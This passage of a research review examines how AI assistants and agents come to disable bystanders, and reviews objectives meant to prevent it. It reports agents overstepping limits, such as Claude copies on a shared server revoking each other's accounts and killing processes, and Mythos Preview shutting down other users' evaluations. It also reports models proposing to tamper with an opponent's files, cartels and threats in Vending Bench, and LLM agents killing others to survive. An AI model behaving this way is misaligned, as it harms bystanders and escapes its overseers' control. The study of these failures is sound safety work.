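A companion character in a video game is more like an assistant, because its job is to support the player. In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed one whose objective includes the player's empowerment, or control over the future. On each turn the companion takes the action with the highest expected value of

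0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment.

Transfer empowerment is how much the companion's actions can affect what the player perceives. It gives the companion a reason to stay where it can be useful, for example by following the player down a narrow corridor it would otherwise avoid.

The researchers tried this in a small dungeon game where enemies chase and shoot the nearest character. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion killed the enemy, even if that enemy did not threaten the companion. It did this as long as the player's empowerment had a weight above zero, whatever the other two weights were. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion can raise the player's part of the sum by killing the enemy. Stepping into the line of fire would also have protected the player.

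The formula has no term for the enemy, just as the objective of Yang and colleagues' assistants has no term for the bystander. A harmless person standing in a doorway could also reduce the player's options, and the formula would favour shooting that person if this were the most effective way to restore them.

Salge and Polani write that a robot maximising a person's empowerment will neutralise threats that would kill or maim the person "or even just impede their freedom of movement." In their simulation, the impediment was a laser barrier, which the robot could block with its body. They did not test what the robot would do if the impediment were another person.

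At first, the companion protected the player only if it could plan more steps ahead than the player had health points. Otherwise it could not foresee the player's death, and it had no reason to prevent injuries because a wounded player had as many options as a healthy one. The researchers then changed the rules so that, for example, half of a character's actions failed once it had lost half its health. This gave the companion a reason to prevent injuries as well as deaths. The result suggests that whether a planner disables someone may depend on details such as its time horizon and how the designers represent harm to the user.

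The companion used a model of the game to simulate the results of each possible action, then picked the best. It didn't learn any of this behavior, so there was no training during which the killing could have become more common. Its model also predicted the enemies' moves exactly, so it could be surer that an attack would help than an assistant that treats the bystander's moves as random can be.

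The evidence is also qualitative. It comes from a few hand-built scenes, with weights that the researchers found by experimenting. *A quantitative study of interactions*, a master's thesis at Aalto University with Guckelsberger as advisor, tested the method on a larger scale, in 39,240 games on 120 maps, with a search algorithm as the player. Settings meant to make the character hostile reduced the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. This casts doubt on how well the companion's behaviour in the dungeon scenes would carry over to other games.

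In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) made a character hostile by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. The character, which also planned rather than learned, moved close to the player and got in the way. When it could push, it pushed the player into lava and blocked every route back. When it could heal, it kept the player alive in the lava, with too little health to escape. The researchers attribute this to the character's own empowerment, which was greater while it had a living player to control. When they reduced the weight on that part of the objective, the character let the player die.

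The player in the lava, like a bystander whom an assistant keeps frozen, is alive but has almost no control over anything. But the hostile character scored higher whenever the player had less control, while an assistant whose objective ignores the bystander gains nothing from the bystander's loss of control in itself.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

The designers of all these games supplied the means of attack, but learners sometimes find their own. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects anecdotes about simulated evolution, including one from a 1997 programming tournament at the University of Texas at Austin. The programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board of unlimited size. One entrant had evolved a neural network by repeatedly keeping the networks that won most often and varying them.

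The network could request squares an enormous distance away, and evolution produced networks that did so immediately and won many games. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Evolution kept the networks that made these moves because they won, so the networks did not need to represent memory, crashing or even the fact that they had an opponent.

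This is a single story told two decades later, and it involves evolution rather than the reinforcement learning used to train assistants. It is still a useful warning about fixes that only remove the freeze action, because an assistant that works through software other people rely on may have many ways to stop them that nobody has listed.

Measures like peace may not catch such behaviour either. When Gallego instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to attack his game software, it found five ways to do so. Some multiplied the reward by up to 59 while also improving the social measures meant to show how well the agents were getting along. Gallego had told the model to cheat, so this result is weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

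### From rivals to bystanders

The players in Leibo's and Perolat's games learned to disable others without any reward for the act itself, which makes it more believable that an assistant could learn to do the same. Those players were collecting apples for themselves, but a learning algorithm learns to increase whatever reward it receives, and that reward could equally be based on a user's apples. Learning is harder when the assistant serves someone else, because freezing a bystander raises the assistant's reward only through what the user does next.

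The bigger difference is that a rival for scarce apples hurts the player nearly all the time, while a bystander might cross the user's path once an hour. A tag in Perolat's game also removes the rival from the map for 25 steps, whereas a freeze in Disempower-Grid lasts three or four steps and leaves the bystander in place, possibly in the way. Both differences reduce what an assistant can gain from freezing a bystander. But a freeze takes the assistant only one action, while a player has to spend time chasing and aiming to tag a rival.

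The games' designers also chose conditions that produce conflict, because they wanted to study it. Their results suggest that learners readily find a disabling action when it increases their reward, but don't show how often a real assistant would benefit from disabling someone who isn't competing with its user.

A modified version of Gathering could test more directly whether an assistant learns to disable a bystander because it helps its user. One player would be the user and the other the bystander. The assistant would be a third agent, the only one with the beam, and its reward would be the number of apples the user collects. The bystander would gather a different fruit that grows along the same paths, so it would sometimes be in the way but would never take an apple. If the assistant still learned to tag the bystander, competition over apples could not be the reason.

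## Language-model agents that act against others

The modified Gathering game would test a small agent that starts untrained. Many assistants that people now use are language-model agents, which are language models that can run commands, browse websites or send email as they work on a task over many steps. They often work in codebases, calendars and company records that other people share, so they have bystanders too.

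An assistant in Disempower-Grid learns all its behavior from one score. A language-model agent has already been through long training and gets its goal from a written prompt, so if it disables somebody, the cause may be the training, the prompt or both. It also matters who benefits, because we learn little about what an agent would do for a user from seeing it attack to save itself.

### Prompts that offer an attack

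In an experiment reported in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), some agents killed another agent to stay alive. The experiment placed two agents side by side on a grid with no food. Each agent started with 20 units of energy, used one to stay still or two to move, and died when it ran out. It could give energy to the other agent, or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

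The attackers gained energy for themselves, and there was no user to benefit. In a separate test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from behind a lethal poison zone, and GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials. So the same survival-seeking behavior could also work against a user.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to survival instincts that models pick up from human writing. But the prompt may explain much of this behavior, since it told every agent that it would die without energy and that it could kill others to take their energy. Human writing can't be the whole explanation, because all eight models had learned from it and five never attacked.

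The researchers probably ran only six trials per condition, since every attack rate is a multiple of one sixth and the published spreads in how often agents shared energy fit that number exactly. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, which they take as a sign that its earlier aggression may reflect genuine survival instincts. With six trials per condition, that is a fall from five attacks to one. If the added sentence made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

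Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025), like the chess experiments by Bondarenko and colleagues, used a small test designed to draw out cheating. The target was the opponent in a game of tic-tac-toe, and the prompt gave the model its goal. Each model read a description of a game it was about to lose as X, because O threatened to complete two diagonals and X could block only one. The description also listed the game's files, including one that controlled the opponent, and a command for editing them. The model then had to name its next action.

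The table shows how often each model proposed to change the opponent's file. The figures in brackets are for changes to any file, including the one that stored the board.

| Instruction in the system prompt | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Aim to win | 0% (0%) | 0% (6%) | 0% (0%) |
| Do anything to win | 0% (28%) | 8% (62%) | 0% (36%) |
| Aim to win, as an "evil" agent | 1% (11%) | 12% (75%) | 0% (48%) |
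| Always find a creative way to win | 5% (63%) | 12% (80%) | 6% (81%) |
| Never consider a losing move | 0% (3%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

Models proposed tampering with the opponent only when the prompt encouraged them to be ruthless, evil or creative. The prompt therefore explains most of this behaviour, but o3-mini proposed tampering more often than the other models under the same prompts, which suggests that training matters too.

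Even then, the models usually chose to change the board, which was the better choice. If the squares have their usual numbering, X can't complete a line from this position even against the worst possible play, so weakening the opponent could have earned a draw at best. A model that chose to tamper with the opponent had therefore probably misjudged what would help it win. The files did not exist, so the models only described what they would do. Malmqvist acknowledges that listing the files and the editing command may have made tampering more likely.

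People raise a similar objection to the 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In one contrived scenario, some models let an executive die. The executive had planned to replace the model, so the scenario was also a poor stand-in for an assistant helping its user.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the other scenarios, in which a model could blackmail an executive or leak company secrets. It found no harmful action in 48 runs, three in each of 16 conditions, and concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios. Three runs per condition are too few to show that any particular model is safe, because a model that did harm a third of the time would still produce three harmless runs about 30% of the time. Together, the 48 runs do suggest that harmful behaviour was uncommon. If the rate were 10% in every condition, 48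 harmless runs would occur less than 1% of the time. The models may have improved since 2025, or they may have recognised a published test.

### A fight over one server

Agents came much closer to disabling others for the sake of an assigned task in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic ran three copies of the same Claude model for four hours on a shared server, where each copy had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others.

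Every model Anthropic tested soon treated other agents as saboteurs and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

Disabling an account is a lot like freezing a bystander. Here it was a means for an agent to keep its own version running, which it could not do while another agent kept replacing that version. One agent running the model Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and wrote that this would stop them from deploying. It also recognized the possible harm, describing the idea as "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

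The agents that lost their accounts fit the definition of a bystander, but unlike the patient on the hospital ward, they were also rivals. One program can't be written both entirely in Rust and entirely in TypeScript, so each agent could succeed only if the others failed. A closer test, like the modified Gathering game, would give the second agent a compatible job, such as backing up the server, that only occasionally slows the first one down.

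The instructions created the conflict but, as Anthropic describes them, did not ask for sabotage, so the models' willingness to attack must have come from their training. Training also seems to affect how the fight ends. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Anthropic does not trace this difference to any particular part of the training.

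The truce figure also makes Mythos 5 look less forceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent ended the conflict by force and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce. Counting how episodes end misses the time the other agents spent locked out, just as a bystander's final position would not show how often an assistant had frozen them. Anthropic adds that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

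The experiment may exaggerate the problem in other ways. Anthropic chose tasks that could not all succeed, and it ran all three agents on the same model. Anthropic found in several other experiments that copies of one model tend to act alike, so if one agent was inclined to retaliate, the other two probably were too. A human colleague might have asked who else was working on the server. Still, Anthropic writes that behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment.

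Agents can also block one another without attacking anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. As with the scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, each request helps one agent slightly, or seems to, and leaves less for everyone else.

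### Hostility that came from training

The server experiment compares finished models, which differ in many ways. Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing simulated businesses, provides more direct evidence about training. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. When it left both out of the training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

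This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models because Anthropic removed the suspected cause, but it isn't conclusive, since Opus 4.8 presumably differed from its predecessors in other ways too. The behavior also differs from disabling a bystander to help a user, because threatening a rival doesn't stop the rival from acting, and Claude was competing for its own simulated business, not helping a separate user.

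The finding may still matter for assistants, because developers have a good reason to train them to protect their users from exploitation by other agents. If such training makes an assistant quick to see other agents as opponents, the assistant may treat a harmless bystander as one. The agents on Anthropic's server made a similar mistake when they assumed that colleagues with conflicting instructions were saboteurs.

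Developers' published tests would seldom catch this behaviour. Anderson writes that, apart from some basic capability tests for Opus 5, Vending Bench Arena is the only test involving several agents in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran on it. A single test of competing businesses can't show whether an assistant would disable somebody who isn't competing with its user. It also doesn't measure how such behaviour changes during training, as the first gridworld experiment did for freezing.

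### When other people's work stops

An incident at Anthropic affected real bystanders. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model ended it in a way that took down all users' similar evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists the case among reckless, deceptive and unauthorised actions that early versions of the model took while pursuing goals users had given them.

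The other users were not competing with the researcher, so they were bystanders. But stopping their evaluations did not help the researcher, who wanted only one job to end. The harm was therefore a side effect, even if the broader command was the easiest one to write. On the shared server, locking others out did help the agent with its task, but those others were rivals. Unlike the gridworld, neither case combines a true bystander with a gain from disabling them.

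Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicate it is aware the actions are transgressive. This does not establish that Mythos 5 disables bystanders, because a destructive action may harm only the user, for instance by deleting the user's own files.

The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face affected outsiders far more, but it is a different kind of case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the OpenAI agents responsible seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer in their cybersecurity evaluation worked, so they were not disabling a bystander for a user's benefit.

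### Whether the bystander can object

A patient notices at once when a wheelchair stops, but someone whose file or booking an agent has changed may find out much later and may not know that an agent was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined how 63 public documents about AI agents deal with such people. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

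Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of the documents and partly visible in another 15. Only one document clearly described a way for a person to challenge what an agent had done, and it discussed AI design in general rather than a working agent. Two clearly described how to undo or repair an agent's actions, six described a check before a consequential action, and 37 clearly described logs or other records of what an agent did.

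Logs mainly help the people who can read them. An airline's log might show that an agent cancelled one passenger's ticket at another's request, but the passenger who lost the ticket can't see the log and may have no case number to quote. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person who authorises an agent and the person who needs a remedy are often different people. The user's consent therefore does little to protect a bystander.

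The counts are better read as a sign of what people who write about agents tend to leave out than as a survey of products. A company may have a complaints procedure that its technical documents don't mention, and a research paper has little reason to describe one. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, one person did the main coding, and they report no completed check by a second coder.

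Even a person who notices the harm may be unable to trace the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. That company can see the traffic but not the account behind it. The firm that hosts the language model knows the account but can't see what the agent does outside the model. Hugging Face had this problem during the July attack, because the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source.

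Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised investigator plant an unusual string of characters where the agent will read it. The model's host then searches its logs for that string within a short period and finds the account using the model. The method requires a hosted model and something that the agent is likely to read. It might have worked on Anthropic's shared server, where agents examined one another's processes, but an agent that had already lost its account there would have needed somebody else to plant the string. Finding the account using the model only gives the victim somebody to complain to and doesn't restore anyone's access.

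### Estimating a bystander's loss from logs

If an agent locks out a person or another agent, it would be useful to know how much control the target has lost. In Disempower-Grid, the researchers could copy the state of the grid and simulate many futures, which is rarely possible on a real website or server. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead estimates effective empowerment from text logs. Kleiman-Weiner also worked on the gridworld papers.

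Their method has four steps:

1. They collect many logs of an agent at work. From each they take what the agent observed, what it did next and what it observed some time later.
2. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation come out similar.
3. They train two scoring functions to pick out the real later observation from others drawn at random. One is given only the current observation, and the other is also given the action.
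4. They subtract one score from the other and average the result:

estimated empowerment = average of (score with the action − score without it).

As with the original formula, the result is near zero if knowing the action does not help to predict what comes later.

Song and colleagues also calculated empowerment directly in small text-based games, and the estimates ranked situations similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the same grid position could be described in several ways, their method's typical error was about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that counted each description as a different state.

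In one of their experiments, agents had to find a username and password on a website and log in before they could do their tasks. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when agents typed valid details and −0.094 bits when they typed invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the approximation can.) Losing an account is roughly the reverse of logging in, so a bystander's estimated empowerment should fall when an assistant disables their account. To measure the loss, a researcher would estimate the bystander's empowerment from logs with the assistant present, do the same with a reference assistant, and subtract.

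Error messages could hide that loss. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, smaller models made up many invalid commands and received many different errors. Because the errors depended on the commands, the method gave these models high empowerment although they controlled almost nothing. Suppose a bystander uses four commands equally often and each has a different result, which gives two bits of empowerment. If an assistant disables the bystander's account and every command then returns the same refusal, the bystander has zero bits. But if each refusal repeats the name of the command, the four results are still distinct, and a calculation from the logs could still give two bits.

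A similar error could occur when a bystander goes elsewhere. In a web-browsing test, one model left the test site for real external websites in 40% of its logs, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it finish its tasks. An agent locked out of a shared server might likewise use other systems and appear to have plenty of control even though it could no longer do its job.

The method also needs a lot of data. Song and colleagues used at least 800 logs for each of their games, although their estimates stabilized with about half the data. A single incident would supply far too little, so a repeated experiment would be more suitable. Anthropic's server experiment, with three agents in each of 120 episodes, should have produced 360 agent logs per model. Researchers could run the same agents alone on the server as a reference, then check whether the estimate falls at the moment one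 agent disables another's account.

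## Objectives and rules meant to protect bystanders

If researchers can estimate how much control a bystander loses, they can also include that loss in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this with *joint empowerment*, where the assistant's score is the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They had claimed in an earlier conference abstract that extensions of this kind let an assistant empower one person without harming another, but their full results show a drawback for the user.

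### Adding the bystander's empowerment

The researchers tested joint empowerment on the 110 layouts with keys. The user-only objective had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Across those 106, the assistant using joint empowerment raised the bystander's reward and lowered the user's (p < 0.001 for each). The p-values don't measure how much the user lost, but in one layout they plotted, the user still did better than with an assistant acting at random.

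The figures for the bystander's empowerment are inconsistent. The first version's main text reports a gain in 52% of the 106 layouts and no significant effect in the other 48%. Its appendix counts 51 layouts with a gain and 55 without, which reverses the two shares. The revised version repeats the 52% figure.

The way the researchers sorted the layouts is a bigger problem. They compared the last five rounds of training with the first five and counted a layout as disempowering if the user's empowerment had risen while the bystander's had fallen. A group selected partly because the bystander's empowerment didn't fall will naturally show a gain, so its significant result is weak evidence. The averages are more useful. The bystander ended 2.08% above the random-assistant baseline in one group and 0.59% below it in the other, which comes to less than 1% above the baseline overall, whichever group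 was larger. Joint empowerment therefore left bystanders about as well off as a random assistant would, which is still clearly better than the user-only objective.

The assistant in these layouts pushed and pulled boxes but could not freeze anyone, and nobody appears to have tested joint empowerment with a freeze action since. In the three-cell corridor, freezing the bystander lowers the two people's combined empowerment, so an assistant that calculated combined empowerment exactly would not do it.

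The Monte Carlo estimate used in training could give the opposite answer. The corridor bystander has only two possible positions, and each simulation follows their first move with two random ones, so their final position doesn't depend on the first move. Their estimated empowerment is therefore zero even if nobody freezes them (ignoring the times when the user is in their way). A freeze can't reduce it further but still raises the user's estimate, so an assistant trained on the sum would freeze the bystander. This is an extreme case, because a bystander with more room would have some estimated empowerment to lose, but it shows that adding a term for the bystander helps only if a freeze lowers the bystander's estimate.

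### How much the bystander should count

The user's and the bystander's empowerment need not have equal weight. If the bystander's empowerment has weight w, freezing the corridor bystander adds 0.459 bits to the assistant's score for the user and subtracts w × 1 bit for the bystander, so the freeze raises the total score if w is below 0.459. If the bystander could choose freely among three places instead of two, the freeze would remove 1.585 bits of their empowerment, and for the same gain to the user it would raise the total score only if w were below 0.29.

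People with more control to lose therefore get more protection, which disadvantages people who have less. Suppose the bystander is a patient who is still learning to steer a wheelchair and gets into the right-hand cell on only one attempt in three. If he tries half the time, his effective empowerment is 0.191 bits. He is in the user's way less often, but freezing him in the alcove still gives the user 0.230 bits. An assistant that weights the two people equally would therefore freeze him, though it would leave a better driver alone.

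Adding more people can also make things worse for one of them. If a single freeze gave three people 0.459 bits each, their combined gain of 1.377 bits would outweigh the one bit an ordinary bystander loses.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way of combining people's power that gives extra protection to those who have little. They measure power by goals instead of mutual information. For each goal a person might have, C is the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. One person's power is

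I = log₂(sum of C² over all possible goals),

if we use the exponent they favour. The power of everyone together is

P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people),

where a larger ξ means more concern about inequality.

In the earlier corridor example, if each cell is a goal, ξ is 1 and there is no discounting, freezing the learner raises the user's power from 1.430 to 1.585 bits and lowers the learner's from 0.152 to 0. The sum of the two rises by 0.003 bits, so an objective that simply added them would slightly favor freezing him. P falls from −0.346 to −0.415, so Heitzig and Potham's objective counts against it.

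Heitzig and Potham also prove a limit on trading one person's power for other people's. If everyone starts with 1 bit of power, no gain to k others can make up for reducing one person to 0 bits, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1, where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. When ξ is 1, no gain to one other person is enough, but two others could make up for the loss if each rose above 2 bits. When ξ is 2, even three others could not. They concede that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

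The objective treats everyone alike and gives the user no priority. That might suit a hospital's robot, since the hospital is responsible for both nurses and patients. It suits a personal assistant less well, because its buyer presumably expects it to favour them. Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise and that an assistant may not know what actions each bystander can take. The weights are also unlikely to be chosen neutrally, because buyers and the companies competing for them gain from a low weight on bystanders, who take no part in the sale. A hospital that sets rules for every device on its wards seems better placed to choose the weights.

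Heitzig and Potham's work is theoretical, and they list some awkward incentives for their robot. It might, for example, give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if correct beliefs led to worse results for the group. A robot that misled a nurse and a patient into avoiding each other would not be empowering them.

Higher empowerment may not be useful to the bystander. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give a person broad influence over things irrelevant to their goals. A joint assistant might then compensate a patient for a blocked door by giving them control over forty light switches. This couldn't happen in Disempower-Grid, where empowerment depends only on a person's position, but it could in a richer environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

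### Sharing the bystander's rewards

An assistant's reward could instead include a share of the bystander's reward. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) tested rewards of this kind in a small crafting game. Two agents each had to make a box in a factory that needed a key, and there was only one key. The first agent's reward included the second agent's, multiplied by a "caring coefficient".

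With a coefficient below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key. It scored −24, and the second agent, unable to do its task, scored −123. With a coefficient between about 0.011 and 1, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the second agent's to −33. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent waited and let the second agent use the key first.

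The threshold of 0.011 is the first agent's saving of 1 divided by the second agent's loss of 90. In the invented shift on the hospital ward, freezing the patient gives the nurse 2 more arrivals and the patient 6 fewer, so the threshold is 1/3 by the same calculation. Very little concern for others is enough to prevent carelessness, because the careless agent gains so little from it, but preventing a freeze that really helps the user takes much more.

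Most of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' formulas count other agents' prospects only after the acting agent has finished. The assistant therefore gets no penalty for three-step freezes that end before then, no matter how many it uses. A robot protecting the patient would need another of their formulas, designed for agents that act at the same time, which counts the others' rewards at every step.

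One of their variants penalises the acting agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but gives no credit for leaving them better off. This lets earlier help offset later harm, though it seems a natural way to tell an assistant to do no harm. Suppose the ward robot first raises the patient's arrivals from 6 to 10 by clearing trolleys, then cuts them to 4 by freezing him. Applied to arrivals over the shift, the variant counts a loss of 2 instead of 6. The nurse gains 2 from the freeze, so freezing the patient improves the robot's score whenever the penalty coefficient is below 1. If the full loss of 6 counted, it would do so only below 1/3.

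Too much concern for one bystander can hurt another. In another example from the same paper, the shortest way to an exit runs through one agent's garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the garden's owner, the acting agent takes a longer route. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too.

### Penalties for changing the environment

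Other researchers have tried to make agents cautious without telling them much about other people. An *impact penalty* changes the objective to

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline,

where β sets how much the deviation matters. The baseline can be the initial state, or the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect the main unsolved problems with such penalties to design choices of this kind. There seem to be no published tests of these penalties on a freeze, so the applications below are inferences from their definitions.

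The wrong baseline could make a robot stop people from moving. If the robot is penalized for deviations from the initial state, including changes in people's positions, a patient who wheels himself down the corridor increases the penalty. The robot could keep the penalty low by locking his brakes.

*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), avoids this mistake. It penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. The reachability of a state is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach it. When γ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever reaching the state.

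A freeze that wears off after three steps puts no state permanently out of reach, so the version with γ at 1 would not penalise it. With γ at 0.9, if a state was one step away but can't be reached until the freeze ends, it is now four steps away and its reachability falls from 0.9 to about 0.66. With γ at 0.99, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.96.

Repeated freezes are a harder problem. A robot that locks the brakes again every three steps can keep the patient still all day, even though it could stop and let him go at any moment. With γ at 1, the robot would receive no penalty for the entire day. Reversibility is a poor guide to the effect on the patient because it depends on what the robot could do next, not on what it actually does.

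*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals. According to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the method avoided side effects in some simple problems even with randomly chosen goals, and a later version worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated environment. For the ward robot, the penalty would depend on which goals the engineers included. Locking a patient's brakes barely affects the robot's ability to move trolleys, so if the goals were all about trolleys, there would be almost no penalty. If some goals involved the patient's position, AUP would penalise locking the brakes for changing the robot's control over him, even if that control increased.

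Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, and Heitzig and Potham, point out that both methods measure what the acting agent can do. An engineer could measure the patient's reachability instead. A three-step freeze would then multiply the reachability of every place he might go by 0.9³, or about 0.73, regardless of distance. The resulting penalty is much closer to what he loses, but it still disappears as γ approaches 1.

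Impact penalties can also make an agent worse at its main task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a later paper on AUP, notes that this may tempt developers to cut corners on safety to gain a competitive advantage. The temptation is probably stronger when the user notices the lost performance and only strangers benefit from the penalty.

### Harm and failing to help

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens and colleagues measure harm more directly, by how much worse off a person is than they would have been in the same circumstances if the agent had taken some default action.

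In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so a definition that compares Alice's choice with everything else she could have done implies that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues find it more intuitive that she merely failed to benefit him, and their definition gives this result when keeping the clubs is the default.

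If we measure harm against the assistant doing nothing, leaving a bystander behind a box causes no harm. Freezing the patient on the ward does, because he would otherwise have made 6 more arrivals. An engineer could subtract some multiple of this harm from the robot's reward.

Measuring harm by where the bystander ends up misses part of what a freeze does. The corridor bystander would have stayed in the alcove half the time anyway. In those cases a one-step freeze doesn't change where they end up, but they still lose a full bit of empowerment. Locking somebody's brakes whenever they happen to be sitting still does not seem harmless. Richens and colleagues' definition can count it as harm, but only if the person's utility includes being free to move.

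### Removing the reward for a freeze

The methods so far weigh the bystander's loss against the agent's gain. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead exclude from the agent's score any benefit that reaches it through a "delicate" part of the environment. They call a part delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it.

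In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so. The researchers then trained an agent whose score was calculated as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing the person could no longer raise that score, so the agent took the long path.

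The agent could still respond to what actually happened. When the researchers made it choose a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short path. A ward robot built this way could likewise send the nurse through the corridor after somebody else had stopped the patient.

To apply the method to a freeze, an engineer would treat the bystander's movement as delicate and calculate the user's empowerment as if the bystander had moved normally. In the corridor, the user's empowerment would then count as 1.126 bits with or without the freeze, as long as the simulation starts before the freeze. This removes the assistant's *instrumental control incentive*, its reason to control the bystander to raise its score. The engineer would not need to decide how much the bystander's freedom is worth, which is a large advantage over joint empowerment.

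An assistant with no reason to freeze people also has no reason to avoid it. In the corridor, freezing the bystander would earn the same reward as doing nothing, so the assistant might do it at random. A small penalty for each freeze would break the tie. More broadly, Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do much damage. In a simulated recommender system, their method reduced the drift in users' preferences, but some drift occurred even when the system chose articles at random. A bystander on a crowded grid isn't very stable either, because any box that the assistant moves for the user may end up in the bystander's way.

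The method also requires knowing how the bystander would have moved. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't reveal the effects they want to measure. A gridworld program can rerun the same moment without the freeze, but a hospital would have to rely on a model of the patient. If that model always predicted that he would stay out of the way, the robot would overestimate the nurse's freedom and plan badly for her.

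### Taking the freeze action away

Not giving the assistant a freeze action is much simpler, and Disempower-Grid has a setting for this. Engineers could also penalize the action. The corridor freeze was worth about 1.24 bits over its three steps, so any larger penalty would stop it there. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a penalty for barging would work in their ice-cream example, and a freeze is just as easy to name and count. For a known, discrete action, I expect removing or penalizing the action itself to be more reliable than a general impact penalty.

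Neither fix stops an assistant from using a box to trap the bystander, and removing the action does harm if stopping someone is sometimes right. The patient's wheelchair might be rolling towards a staircase, or into the path of a team rushing to a cardiac arrest. Suppose such an emergency happens once in 500 shifts, and stopping the wheelchair prevents an injury as bad as 1,000 lost arrivals. The ability to lock the brakes is then worth 2 arrivals per shift. Leaving that ability with a robot that freezes the patient for the nurse's convenience loses a net 4 arrivals per shift, so the hospital should remove it if those are the only two choices. If an emergency happens once in 100 shifts, the hospital should keep it.

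A better arrangement would separate the emergency brake from the nurse's score. A sensor that the robot cannot trigger could lock the wheelchair's brakes near a staircase. For less urgent cases, the robot could ask permission, but it would have to ask the patient or someone responsible for him, because the nurse's permission protects him very little when she benefits.

A path-specific objective needs a similar exception, because if the engineers exclude every benefit that comes from controlling the patient's movement, they also exclude the benefit of keeping him from falling down the stairs.

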